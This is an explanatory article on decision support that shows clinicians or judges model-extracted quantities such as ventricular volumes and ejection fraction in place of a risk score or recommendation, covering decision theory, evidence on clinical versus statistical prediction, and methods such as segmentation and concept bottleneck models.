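# Showing decision-makers extracted quantities instead of an algorithm's verdict

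## What are extracted covariates and intermediate quantities?

An extracted covariate is a named attribute of a case that a machine-learning model has extracted from raw data such as images, text or sound. One example is the number of earlier incidents recorded in a social worker's case file. In statistics, a covariate is a variable recorded for each case alongside the outcome of interest. An intermediate quantity is a value, meaningful in its own right, that lies between the raw data and a final prediction, as a tumour's volume lies between a scan and a survival forecast. Many decision-support systems go on to produce a score, which sums up the case in one number (usually the predicted probability of an outcome), or a recommendation of which option to choose. Quantities-only support displays the covariates or quantities without a score or recommendation, and leaves the doctor, judge or caseworker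 to weigh them.

The terms "extracted covariate" and "intermediate quantity" overlap. A tumour's volume is an extracted covariate because a model measured it on the scan, and an intermediate quantity because a survival model takes it as an input. A list of prior incidents may not be an input to any further model, in which case it is only an extracted covariate.

### The ultrasound example

Echocardiography, the ultrasound imaging of the heart, produces short videos in which the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, fills and contracts. Suppose that a model outlines the chamber in every frame and estimates that it holds 120 ml when full and 72 ml after it contracts. The difference of 48 ml is the stroke volume, the blood that leaves with one beat. Dividing it by the full volume gives the ejection fraction, by the standard formula that *Measuring Left Ventricular Volumes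 in Two-Dimensional Echocardiography Image Sequence Using Level-set Method* sets out:

ejection fraction = (120 − 72) / 120 = 40%

A second model could estimate, from the ejection fraction and the patient's age and blood tests, a 20% chance of a hospital stay for heart failure within a year. A rule could turn that risk into advice to start a drug. (The volumes and the 20% are illustrative.) The machine could stop after any of these steps.

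| Last step the machine performs | What the doctor receives | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines the ventricle and measures it | 120 ml and 72 ml | Extracted covariates, also intermediate quantities |
| Computes the ratio | Ejection fraction of 40% | Intermediate quantity |
| Applies a risk model | 20% chance of a hospital stay | Score |
| Applies a decision rule | "Start the drug" | Recommendation |

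Working systems have a similar structure. *Development of automated neural network prediction for echocardiographic left ventricular ejection fraction* describes a pipeline in which a neural network outlines the ventricle in each frame, another model predicts the chamber's length, and the program uses length and area to calculate the two volumes and then the ejection fraction. The pipeline also labels any value below 40% as heart failure with reduced ejection fraction.

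At exactly 40%, the patient in the example would fall just outside that label, but the European Society of Cardiology (2026) would apply it if the patient has heart failure. Its guidelines of 28 August 2026 define "reduced" as anything under 50% and remove the old "mildly reduced" class, which covered 41 to 49%. A heart-failure patient at 45% therefore changed category that day without any change in the heart. Software that displays the category needs revision after such a change, unlike software that displays the percentage.

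Cardiologists already work from measurements prepared by a sonographer, who usually traces the ventricle before the cardiologist signs off the result. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the sonographer with a model for about half of 3,495 ultrasound studies, without telling the cardiologists which half. The cardiologists saw the videos with an outline already on them, could move the outline to change the ejection fraction, and set the final value. The model made no treatment recommendations. Cardiologists changed the initial value by more than 5% in 16.8% of the studies measured by the model and 27.2% of those measured by a sonographer.

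That endpoint measures agreement with a first draft, and the draft itself probably caused part of the agreement. In the AI group, the final values differed by an average of 2.79% from the model's figure but 6.29% from the figure that a cardiologist had earlier reported for the same study. Similar gaps appeared with the sonographers' drafts, and He and colleagues interpret them as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number one sees. So a person who receives only a measurement, and keeps the whole decision, can still rely on the model.

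A cardiologist can correct an outline, but some newer models estimate the ejection fraction directly from the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* (Tupu, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) reports that EchoCLIP, which was trained on more than a million heart videos and the experts' written reports on them, estimates the ejection fraction with an average error of 7.1% on data from outside its training. An error of that size could turn a true value of 40% into an estimate of about 33%, which is below the 35% at which doctors consider an implantable defibrillator. The estimate still counts as an intermediate quantity because it has a name, a unit and a true value that a second scan could approximate, but the doctor can't see how the model produced it.

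### Four stages of automation

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms met the question of where a machine should stop long before hospitals did. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages:

1. Information acquisition: the system gathers and filters data. In the example it picks the usable videos and finds the frames where the heart is fullest and emptiest.
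2. Information analysis: the system integrates the data into an assessment, such as the ejection fraction.
3. Decision selection: the system chooses among actions, or proposes one.
4. Action implementation: the system carries the action out, for instance by placing the order for the drug.

The machine can do more or less of the work in each stage, so a hospital might fully automate measurement but leave the choice of treatment entirely to people. Quantities-only support belongs to the first two stages.

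A risk score also integrates data, so the 20% belongs to information analysis, as the 40% does. The model of Parasuraman and colleagues clearly separates both from recommendations, but it does not separate quantities from scores. Anyone who cites experiments on the stages as support for showing quantities therefore has to check which outputs the experiments compared.

Filtering, which is the first stage's task, can also support decisions by itself. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that shows the decision-maker a subset of a case's features. Highlighting selects from features that already exist, whereas extraction produces them from raw data. A system that reads a 300-page case file may well need to do both.

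### Explanations, interpretable models and summaries

Quantities-only support differs from explainable AI, though the two are easy to confuse because both show something more intelligible than a bare prediction. An explanation in the usual technical sense is an account of a prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines it as a separate model meant to replicate most of the behaviour of a black box, which is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that an explanation cannot match the original everywhere, because one with perfect fidelity would simply be the model. An explanation can also be uninformative. In her example, saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output, look nearly the same for the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian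 husky as for the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

An explanation such as "The risk is high mainly because of the ejection fraction" is a claim about a model, and a doctor would have to examine the model to test it. An extracted quantity such as "The ejection fraction is 40%" is a claim about a patient, which the doctor can test by measuring again. An explanation also comes with a verdict. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to this pairing, arguing that a recommendation fixes the person's attention on one option and that the reasons then serve mostly to defend it. He proposes tools that withhold the recommendation and give evidence for and against each option the person is considering.

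Miller's proposal is similar to quantities-only support, but it requires the system to judge whether each finding counts for or against a hypothesis. A system that only reports quantities can show an ejection fraction of 40% without judging what it is evidence for.

Rudin's remedy is to replace the black box with an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to see how it reaches its output. Her best-known case concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but by her account a model of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. A judge can read the three rules in a few seconds and object to any of them. But the rules still produce a prediction, and their weights come from data rather than from the judge. Quantities-only support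 would show the judge the defendant's age and record without a prediction. Which approach is preferable depends on whether the judge weighs those quantities better than the rules do, and transparency alone cannot settle that.

Free-text summaries also differ from extracted covariates. A language model can condense a patient's notes into "moderately impaired heart function, frail, poor candidate for surgery", which contains no score but does contain judgements. "Moderately" applies an unstated threshold, and "poor candidate" is close to a recommendation. Omissions are also hard to see in prose. A reader notices an empty field for kidney function on a form, but can easily miss that a paragraph doesn't mention the kidneys. Tupu and colleagues list drafting structured reports and extracting findings from free-text reports among the emerging uses of language models in cardiology. A model is extracting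 covariates when it fills fixed fields with defined values, and summarising when it composes an overall impression, even if the software and the source documents are the same.

### Why a score can be an intermediate quantity

A probability does not by itself tell anyone what to do. Let *p* be the patient's chance of a hospital stay, *r* the fraction by which the drug lowers that chance, and *c* the burden of taking the drug (side effects, expense, daily tablets) on a scale where one hospital stay counts as 1. The drug is worth taking when

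*p* × *r* > *c*

With *p* = 0.20 and an assumed *r* of 0.25, the expected benefit is 0.05. A patient who puts the burden, *c*, at 0.03 should take the drug, and a patient who puts it at 0.08 should not, although both have the same score. The ultrasound video can't determine *c*. The score has its own meaning and lies between the data and the answer, so for this decision it is also an intermediate quantity. A recommendation already includes a value of *c*, which may come from the designers or a guideline committee and may differ from the patient's.

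An extracted quantity can also resemble a verdict. An ejection fraction reflects a judgement about which features of a heartbeat matter. A ventricle that goes from 200 ml to 120 ml has the same 40% ejection fraction as the one in the example, but it is far larger and pumps 80 ml per beat instead of 48. A doctor who sees only the ratio cannot tell the two hearts apart. Where a guideline ties an action to a cut-off, the number can also work almost like an instruction. A reading of 34% brings a defibrillator into consideration even if the display never mentions one. In the trial by He and colleagues, the cardiologist's final value fell on the other side of the 35% cut-off from the initial one in 22 of 1,740 studies in the AI group and 54 of 1,755 in the sonographer group. For those patients, a small correction to a measurement could directly affect treatment.

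The boundary is therefore one of degree and depends on how much of the weighing the machine has done before the person begins. In practice, quantities-only support does not include any single number for the outcome at stake. A display of two volumes and an ejection fraction meets that condition when the question is whether the patient will be hospitalized. The 20% risk fails it because it is a single number for the outcome, even though the decision about the drug needs further inputs.

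Showing only the extracted quantities is supposed to bring better decisions because the clinician or judge often has private information, meaning facts about the case that the model's data lack, such as that a patient stopped taking her tablets last month or would refuse an operation. Rudin points out that such facts are hard to combine with a black-box score. COMPAS, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many of them may not know that it is missing. A judge who sees the separate quantities can at least tell which facts are included.

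The other promise is clearer responsibility, since a person who weighed the evidence can give reasons for the decision and can't blame a machine's verdict. The main worry is that people tend to combine several pieces of evidence less accurately than even a simple formula does, and they must do this themselves when they see only the quantities.

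## When should a person do better with the quantities than with a score?

Decision theory provides a simple argument against showing a doctor the separate quantities. Under certain conditions, a good score already contains all the information in them that is relevant to the decision, so weighing them again cannot improve the doctor's decision and may make it worse.

### The argument for the score

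Let *x* stand for all the quantities that a model has extracted from a patient's records, and let *s* be the probability of some bad event given *x*. Suppose that an untreated event costs 1, and that a treatment costs *C* and always prevents the event. The rule for the heart-failure drug then simplifies, and the doctor should treat when

*s* > *C*

The quantities affect the decision under this rule only through *s*. Two patients may differ in age, ejection fraction and kidney function, but if they have the same *s*, the doctor should treat both or neither. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that a rational person who has only the model's signal needs only the probability of each outcome given that signal, and would decide equally well if told only the best action.

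The argument requires a calibrated score, one whose probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 30% have the event. The score must also reflect all the information the quantities contain about the event. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a model that gives every patient the average risk is also calibrated.

People must also agree on the costs, though only to a limited extent. Patients can apply their own *C* to the same *s*, as with the heart-failure drug. But if a patient cares about a different event, or if the treatment harms some patients more than others, one probability isn't enough to make the decision.

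Finally, the doctor must have no private information. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* distinguishes decision-makers who have private information from those who don't, and a calibrated probability directly ensures trustworthy decisions only for the second group. When all these conditions hold, showing the doctor the quantities has no benefit, takes up her time, and creates a risk that she will weigh them wrongly.

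### How private information changes the answer

Now let *z* be a fact that only the doctor has. She needs the probability of the event given both *x* and *z*, and Bayes's rule shows how to get it from the score. Write the risk as odds, so that a 30% risk becomes odds of 3 to 7. Then

odds given *x* and *z* = odds given *x* × *K*

where *K* measures the strength of the doctor's evidence. Among patients with the quantities *x*, it is how many times more common *z* is in those who will have the event than in those who won't.

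If *K* is the same for every patient, the doctor multiplies the odds by it and doesn't need the quantities. Private information alone therefore doesn't justify showing them. The score is not enough when *K* differs between patients with the same score, because she then needs to see *x* to know which *K* applies.

*K* can vary because the doctor's fact sometimes overlaps with what the score already reflects. Suppose the doctor notices that a patient is frail. If the score is high because a sensor recorded a slow walk, it already largely reflects the frailty, and *K* is close to 1. If the score is high because of failing kidneys, the frailty is new information. *K* can also vary because the doctor's fact matters only in combination with one of the quantities, as in the following invented example.

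Patients come in two equally common types, H and L, which a model can tell apart from a scan. Half of each type have a sign that only the doctor sees. In type H, the risk is 50% with the sign and 10% without it, while in type L it is 30% either way. Both types average 30%, so a calibrated model that uses the scan but not the sign gives everyone a score of 30%. Treatment is worthwhile only when the risk is above 35%.

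| Patient | Risk | Best action | Expected cost | Extra cost of the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H with the sign | 50% | Treat | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| H without the sign | 10% | Don't treat | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| L with the sign | 30% | Don't treat | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| L without the sign | 30% | Don't treat | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A doctor who has only the score treats nobody, since 30% is below 35%, and the average cost is 0.30.

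A doctor who has both the score and the sign does better. Half the patients with the sign have a 50% risk and half have a 30% risk. Their average risk is 40%, so she treats them all, with a loss of 0.35 per patient. Patients without the sign have an average risk of 20%, so she leaves them untreated, with an average loss of 0.20. Her average loss across all patients is 0.275.

A doctor who has the type and the sign can take the best action in every row of the table, and her average cost is 0.2625. The improvement of 0.0125 comes entirely from the L patients with the sign. Because she knows their type, she knows the sign is uninformative for them and spares them a treatment that isn't worth its cost. In the formula, the sign's *K* is about 2.3 for type H and exactly 1 for type L, and she cannot tell from the score which to use.

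The advantage depends on an interaction between type and sign, because the sign raises the risk in only one type. A formula that scored type and sign separately and added the points would give no points for type, since the two types have the same average risk, and it would also end at 0.275. If real risks are mostly additive and the doctor's facts do not overlap with the model's, the quantities offer less than they do here.

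Alternatively, the designers could add a box to the screen for the doctor to record the sign, so that the model returns 50%, 10% or 30%. She would then reach 0.2625 by comparing one number with 35%. This requires somebody to have foreseen the sign and collected data on it, which is possible for a common symptom but much harder for the many odd facts a doctor picks up in conversation.

### What mistakes cost

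So far the doctor has combined type and sign perfectly. Suppose instead that she takes the wrong action with probability *e*, whatever the patient. The last column of the table averages 0.125, so her cost becomes

0.2625 + 0.125*e*

At *e* = 0.10 it reaches 0.275. Mistakes in one case out of ten therefore cancel the whole gain from seeing the type.

Her advantage also depends on which cases she gets wrong. People probably err most often in close cases, where an error does little harm. If all her mistakes concerned L patients, where each error loses 0.05, she could be wrong in 25% of all cases before she lost the advantage, but if they all concerned H patients without the sign, where each error loses 0.25, being wrong in 5% of all cases would be enough to lose it.

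The break-even point of 10% also assumes that a doctor who has the score and the sign never errs. She sometimes will, and each mistake adds 0.10 to the loss on average. If she is wrong in 5% of cases, her average loss is 0.28, and the doctor with the quantities breaks even at an error rate of 14%. If both doctors err equally often, the quantities remain the better display until both are wrong half the time. The comparison therefore depends on how many extra mistakes people make when they have to combine the evidence themselves.

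### How well people combine evidence

Psychologists have studied this since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish clinical from mechanical prediction. In the clinical method, a person considers the data informally, sometimes with colleagues at a case conference. In the mechanical method, a formal procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. Both methods start from a given set of data, so comparing them isolates how the data are turned into a prediction, the step left to a person who is shown only the quantities.

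In studies, equations have mostly predicted outcomes better than people have. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) summarised Meehl's book and the research it prompted. He reported that a linear model (a weighted sum of the predictors) with the best-fitting weights outperforms clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical predictors. A typical task in Meehl's book, as Dawes describes it, was to use data such as entrance test scores to predict how professors would rate new PhDs.

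In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which counts against the idea that face-to-face impressions give people the advantage.

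Grove and colleagues compared accuracy, whereas *e* counts wrong actions, so none of these percentages is a value of *e*. A less accurate prediction leads to a wrong action only if it falls on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. Still, the meta-analysis makes it unsafe to assume that experts combine evidence almost without error.

Dawes called a linear model "improper" when its weights are not the best-fitting ones, and presented evidence that improper models also beat intuition, including models that weight every predictor equally. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells a case from Dawes that predicted whether a couple was happy from how often they had sex and how often they argued. All 12 unhappy couples in a colleague's data argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse, though the samples are tiny. Harford adds that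 researchers should ask about the relationship before the counting starts, because counting can provoke a crisis.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) similarly concluded that equal weights are seldom much worse than fitted ones and often better, and that people combine information less well than either. He suspected that equal weights succeed because of a property of regression, not because people combine information so badly that any consistent rule would beat them.

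Inconsistency can reduce a judge's accuracy far more than wrong weights do, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two predictors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, and the ideal formula gives one of them twice the weight of the other. A formula with equal weights still has a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal one. Suppose also that a judge uses the ideal weights on average, but her judgements vary at random from case to case by as much as the ideal predictions themselves vary. Her judgements have a correlation of only 0.71 with the ideal formula.

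It probably also explains why a model of a person's judgements can predict outcomes better than the person does. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes these "bootstrapping" models, which researchers fit to the person's past judgements instead of to the outcomes. They apparently predict better because they keep the person's general policy and drop the variation around it. Dawes claimed that models with randomly drawn weights also predict better than the person, provided that each weight has the right sign.

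Einhorn (1972) tested how well experts rate individual features separately from how well they combine them. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, rated several features of the tissue, and then judged the overall severity of the disease. Their overall judgements were almost useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their feature ratings did predict it. The pathologists had recorded useful information in their ratings but failed to combine it well in their overall judgements.

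With quantities-only support, the machine measures and the expert combines, which reverses Einhorn's arrangement. His evidence suggests that experts are worse at combining than at measuring. Pathologists may be an extreme case, because they seldom learn what happened to a patient years later and so have little chance to correct the weight they give each measurement. Still, anyone who wants people to do the combining needs a reason that outweighs these results.

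### What formulas miss

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason, which is that a person may know a relevant fact that the formula omits. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to include in the equation, and so are countless other facts of this kind.

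But people also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose that decisive facts turn up in 2% of cases, that ignoring one means a loss of 0.5, and that the doctor catches them all. She gains an average of 0.01 per case. If she also finds imaginary exceptions in 10% of the other cases, at the average loss of 0.125 from the table, she loses about 0.012 per case, which is more than she gains, and would have done better to follow the formula throughout. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* cites some evidence of this from the courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that many judges underperform when they override an algorithm's recommendation.

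A decisive fact is a weak argument for showing quantities. The broken leg keeps the man at home whatever his habits are, so the observer can override a score just as well without seeing the quantities. Quantities help most with facts of moderate weight whose meaning depends on the rest of the case, such as the sign in the H and L example, and those are also the facts that people find hard to weigh.

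A person may also do better with the quantities when conditions change. A formula's weights come from past patients, and a new drug or a different mix of patients can make them wrong. The measurements often stay accurate. An ejection fraction of 40% still describes the same contraction after a new drug has halved the risk that goes with it. A doctor who knows that the drug halves everyone's risk can halve the score, but if it works only in some patients, she needs the quantities to tell whose risk has fallen. She also has to learn about the change and estimate its size. A hospital that has noticed the change could refit the model once it has enough new data, so the argument for showing quantities is strongest in the months before then. Even in those months, a simple sum with equal weights might be good enough, because its weights were not fitted to the old data.

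People may also disagree about what the decision is for. A score predicts one outcome, and choosing that outcome is a judgement about what matters.

Dawes discussed a case of this kind, in which the Denver police wanted a new bullet and the city was divided over it. Some people cared about stopping power, and others cared about the severity of injuries and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts could rate each bullet on these qualities, but their expertise gave them no authority over how much each one should count. Dawes used the case to argue for weighting the qualities equally.

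The Denver case supports showing the quantities separately, because citizens can't debate the weights if they see only a total, but it doesn't support combining the quantities by intuition. Once people agree on the weights, a formula can apply them consistently to every bullet, and anyone can check the sum.

### How people adjust a score

A person who sees a score instead of the quantities can still make errors, because if she has private information, she has to decide how far to move away from the score. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes a common mistake at this step, called naïve advice weighting. The person takes a weighted average of her own prediction and the algorithm's, and keeps the weight constant whether or not she has valuable private information.

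Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas every week. In an ordinary week the manager guesses 120 for no good reason, and the shop sells 100. In another week she guesses 140 because she knows about an outdoor concert, and the shop sells 140. If she always averages her guess with the algorithm's prediction, she predicts 110 in the ordinary week, which is off by 10, and 120 in the week of the concert, which is off by 20. She should have used the algorithm's prediction in the ordinary week and her own in the week of the concert. Because she gives the algorithm the same weight every week, she relies on it too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong.

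In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing the algorithm's predictions. They showed the expected bias, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants the algorithm's features, though the algorithm itself could remain a black box. Participants became better at judging when and how far to deviate, and their error fell by 25%. In a third, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to use only their private information in deciding how far to deviate, which reduced error by 34%.

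The H and L example suggests why the features helped. A doctor who sees only the score of 30% has to make the same adjustment for every patient with the sign, and her best option is to raise her risk estimate to 40%. Once she sees the type, she can raise the estimate by 20 points for H and leave it unchanged for L. A constant adjustment is partly a bias, but also a reasonable response to a display that hides the differences between cases.

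However, the participants could still see the algorithm's prediction, so the experiments support showing features next to a score but only indirectly support removing the score. They also took place online and concerned product demand, where a mistake does less harm than in a hospital.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. On average, the contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not. An earlier version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes the disappointing result to radiologists giving the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignoring the correlation between the two.

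A person who ignores the correlation between a model's score and her own evidence counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The shadow raises the odds to 1 to 1, so the model's score is 50%. If a radiologist sees the same shadow and treats the score as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. If the display had listed the shadow as a finding, she would have been more likely to notice that the model had already used it. She could still double count with a list, because findings can be correlated with one another and she may treat them as separate evidence.

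*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and may combine it imperfectly with an AI's recommendation. One of the two main factors in the model is how much the AI's information adds to what the person already has. An accurate AI can therefore be of little use to an expert who looks at the same evidence, and it can leave her worse off if she counts that evidence twice.

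Designers could try to improve the score instead of replacing it. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that when a system gives a predicted label and an ordinary confidence value, even a rational person may be unlikely to discover the best policy, because she would sometimes have to trust a less confident prediction more than a confident one. The paper proposes aligning the model's confidence with the person's own. One sufficient condition is that the model's confidence values are calibrated within each group of cases about which the person is equally confident. The score in the H and L example fails a similar test, since 40% of patients with the sign have the event but only 20% of those without it do. To meet the condition, designers would need records of how confident people were before they saw the model's output, which hospitals don't normally collect.

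Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) draw a more drastic conclusion about scores, which is that the AI should decide some cases alone. People in their study responded too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. The best policy they found lets the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the full prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. The policy has a weakness when private information matters, because a model can be confident about a patient precisely because its data lack the fact that would change the answer. The study also tested predictions, not quantities, so experiments would need to compare the two displays to measure the benefit of showing quantities.

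## How does a model turn raw data into named quantities?

Quantities-only support depends on a machine being able to supply the quantities, and developers have four main ways to obtain them. A network can outline a structure in an image so that the structure can be measured with ordinary arithmetic. A network can also learn a list of named concepts from examples people have labelled. A language model can answer fixed questions about a document. Finally, researchers can search a trained model for patterns that predict an outcome and then name them. These methods differ in who picks the quantities and how much labelling they need.

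### Measuring what a network outlines

Segmentation means assigning each pixel of an image to a structure, such as the left ventricle, or to the background. A network learns to do this from images on which experts have drawn the outlines. During training, a loss function measures how much the network's outline differs from the expert's, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A formula then converts the trained network's outline into a quantity.

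For heart volumes, the usual formula is Simpson's method of discs. *GDKVM* (2025), which presents a network for outlining the heart in ultrasound videos, sets out a version that needs only one view. The program cuts the outlined ventricle into *n* discs of equal height along its long axis, *L*, treats each disc as a circle of diameter *D*, and adds up the volumes:

*V* = (π / 4) × (sum of all *D*²) × (*L* / *n*)

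Suppose the ventricle is 8 cm long and the program cuts it into 20 discs, each 0.4 cm thick. A disc 4.4 cm across has a volume of about 6 ml, and 20 discs averaging that volume add up to the full ventricle's 120 ml in the ultrasound example. The program repeats the calculation on the frame where the heart is smallest to get the 72 ml.

The formula assumes that the ventricle is round in cross-section, which a single view can't confirm. If a disc is 4.4 cm across in that view but 4.0 cm across at right angles to it, the formula overstates the disc's volume by 10%. The American Society of Echocardiography therefore recommends a version that takes the second diameter from a second view. Some views allow only rougher estimates. *Learning from Scarce Labels* (2026) describes how clinicians who film the heart lengthwise from beside the breastbone often estimate volume from the ventricle's width,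 which requires stronger assumptions about its shape. These limitations are one reason researchers build models that estimate the ejection fraction directly from the video.

Drawing outlines takes experts a long time, so developers try to reuse existing ones. In *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected 1.6 million expert outlines from 53 public datasets and used most of the datasets to train SonoBase, a model that outlines whatever structure the user marks with a click or a box. In 100 patients from one heart dataset, the ejection fraction calculated from SonoBase's outlines differed from the reference value by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the user drew a box around the structure, about as much as two human readers differ. A network trained only on that dataset did equally well without a box.

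SonoBase's advantage is that the same model can outline different structures, such as a prostate or a fetal head. Another formula converts the head's circumference into the age of the fetus. A new quantity may therefore require only a new formula and a few labelled examples. For the circumference of the fetal abdomen, measured with handheld probes in Sierra Leone and Tanzania, the average error was 18.9 mm with no local examples, 17.2 mm with five and 13.7 mm with thirty.

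Hospitals also produce labels during routine care. In *Artificial intelligence automation of echocardiographic measurements*, Sahashi, Ieki and colleagues (2025) used 877,983 measurements that staff at a Los Angeles hospital had already made for patients' care. They trained a separate model for each of 18 quantities, such as the diameter of the aorta and the speed of blood through a valve. The labels required almost no extra work, but they covered only quantities that the hospital's sonographers had measured, and some quantities had far fewer labels than others. The hospital could supply 224,042 images with a measured diameter for the left ventricle but only 8,960 for the pulmonary artery.

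A working pipeline can also measure old scans. *A deep learning-based pipeline for large-scale echocardiography data curation and measurements* applied one to an archive of 14,326 heart examinations, a large part of which had no clinical measurements.

### A tissue map for the retina

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for eye scans that uses a second network in place of the formula. The scans are three-dimensional images of the retina from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The first network turns a scan into a tissue map, which assigns every point to one of 15 classes, including healthy layers, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The second network receives only the map and outputs one of four referral suggestions, from "urgent" to "observation only", and a probability for each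 of several diseases.

The two networks learned from different labels. For the first, people outlined tissues on about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, which took as much work as outlining 21 scans completely. For the second, the researchers assembled 14,884 scans with a diagnosis and the correct referral. The finished system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 test patients, about the same as the best two of eight experts who saw only the scans. A single network trained to predict the referral directly from the scan was also wrong for 5.5%, so producing a tissue map first did not measurably reduce accuracy.

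The map proved useful when De Fauw and colleagues tried scans from another manufacturer's machine. The error rate rose to 46.6% because the tissues looked different and the first network mislabelled them. The researchers retrained that network with outlines on 152 scans from the new machine and left the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients) without any new referral labels.

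The designers chose the 15 classes, and the second network can't use anything that the map leaves out. De Fauw and colleagues accept that the map may not contain enough information for some other diseases.

Their viewer shows clinicians the volume of each tissue and maps of its thickness, but it also shows the referral suggestion and the disease probabilities. A hospital could hide those two outputs so that clinicians see only the quantities, and a developer who built the viewer that way from the start would not need the 14,884 referral labels for training. But a list of volumes leaves out information that the second network receives, such as the position and shape of a pocket of fluid. The thickness maps give clinicians part of this information.

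The viewer can also show where a measurement is doubtful. The researchers trained five copies of the first network, and each produces its own map. The clinician can switch between the five maps, which match where the scan is clear and tend to differ where it is ambiguous.

### Concept bottleneck models

Many useful attributes can't be measured by tracing an outline. For example, a radiologist examining an arthritic knee grades how severe the bone spurs are and how far the gap in the joint has narrowed. A concept bottleneck model learns to reproduce such judgements and then predicts an outcome from them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks and tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

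The model has two parts. The first, *g*, predicts the concepts from the image. The second, *f*, uses only those predictions to predict the outcome. For the knees, Koh and colleagues used ten concepts that radiologists had graded, and the outcome was the overall severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the outcome was one of 200 species. A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to one unit per concept and adding a penalty when a unit's value differs from the label.

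The loss for one case is then

loss = error in the outcome + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Suppose a knee has a true grade of 3 and the model predicts 2.6, for a squared error of 0.16. The radiologist graded the bone spurs 2 and the model predicts 1.5, for a squared error of 0.25, and the other concepts are correct. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.41. With λ = 0.01, it is about 0.16, and the training program has little reason to correct the spurs.

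This formula describes joint training, in which the program adjusts *f* and *g* together. Koh and colleagues also tried training the two parts separately. In sequential training, *g* learns from the concept labels alone, and *f* then learns to predict the outcome from *g*'s predictions. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels, so it receives predicted concepts only when the model is in use.

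| Training | What *f* learns from | Error on knees (grade points) | Error on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts, with *g* fixed | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predicted concepts, with *g* still changing | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For the knees, using concepts did not reduce accuracy, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the overall grade. For the birds, it raised the error rate by 2 to 7 percentage points. But when the researchers changed the backgrounds of the bird photographs, the concept models got 48% to 50% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 63% for an ordinary network that had learned to associate each species with a type of scenery.

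A user can also correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change its value, and *f* recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted values of two concepts per knee with the dataset's labels, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This experiment measured the benefit of accurate corrections, but not how often a radiologist would make them.

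### Leaving the last step to a person

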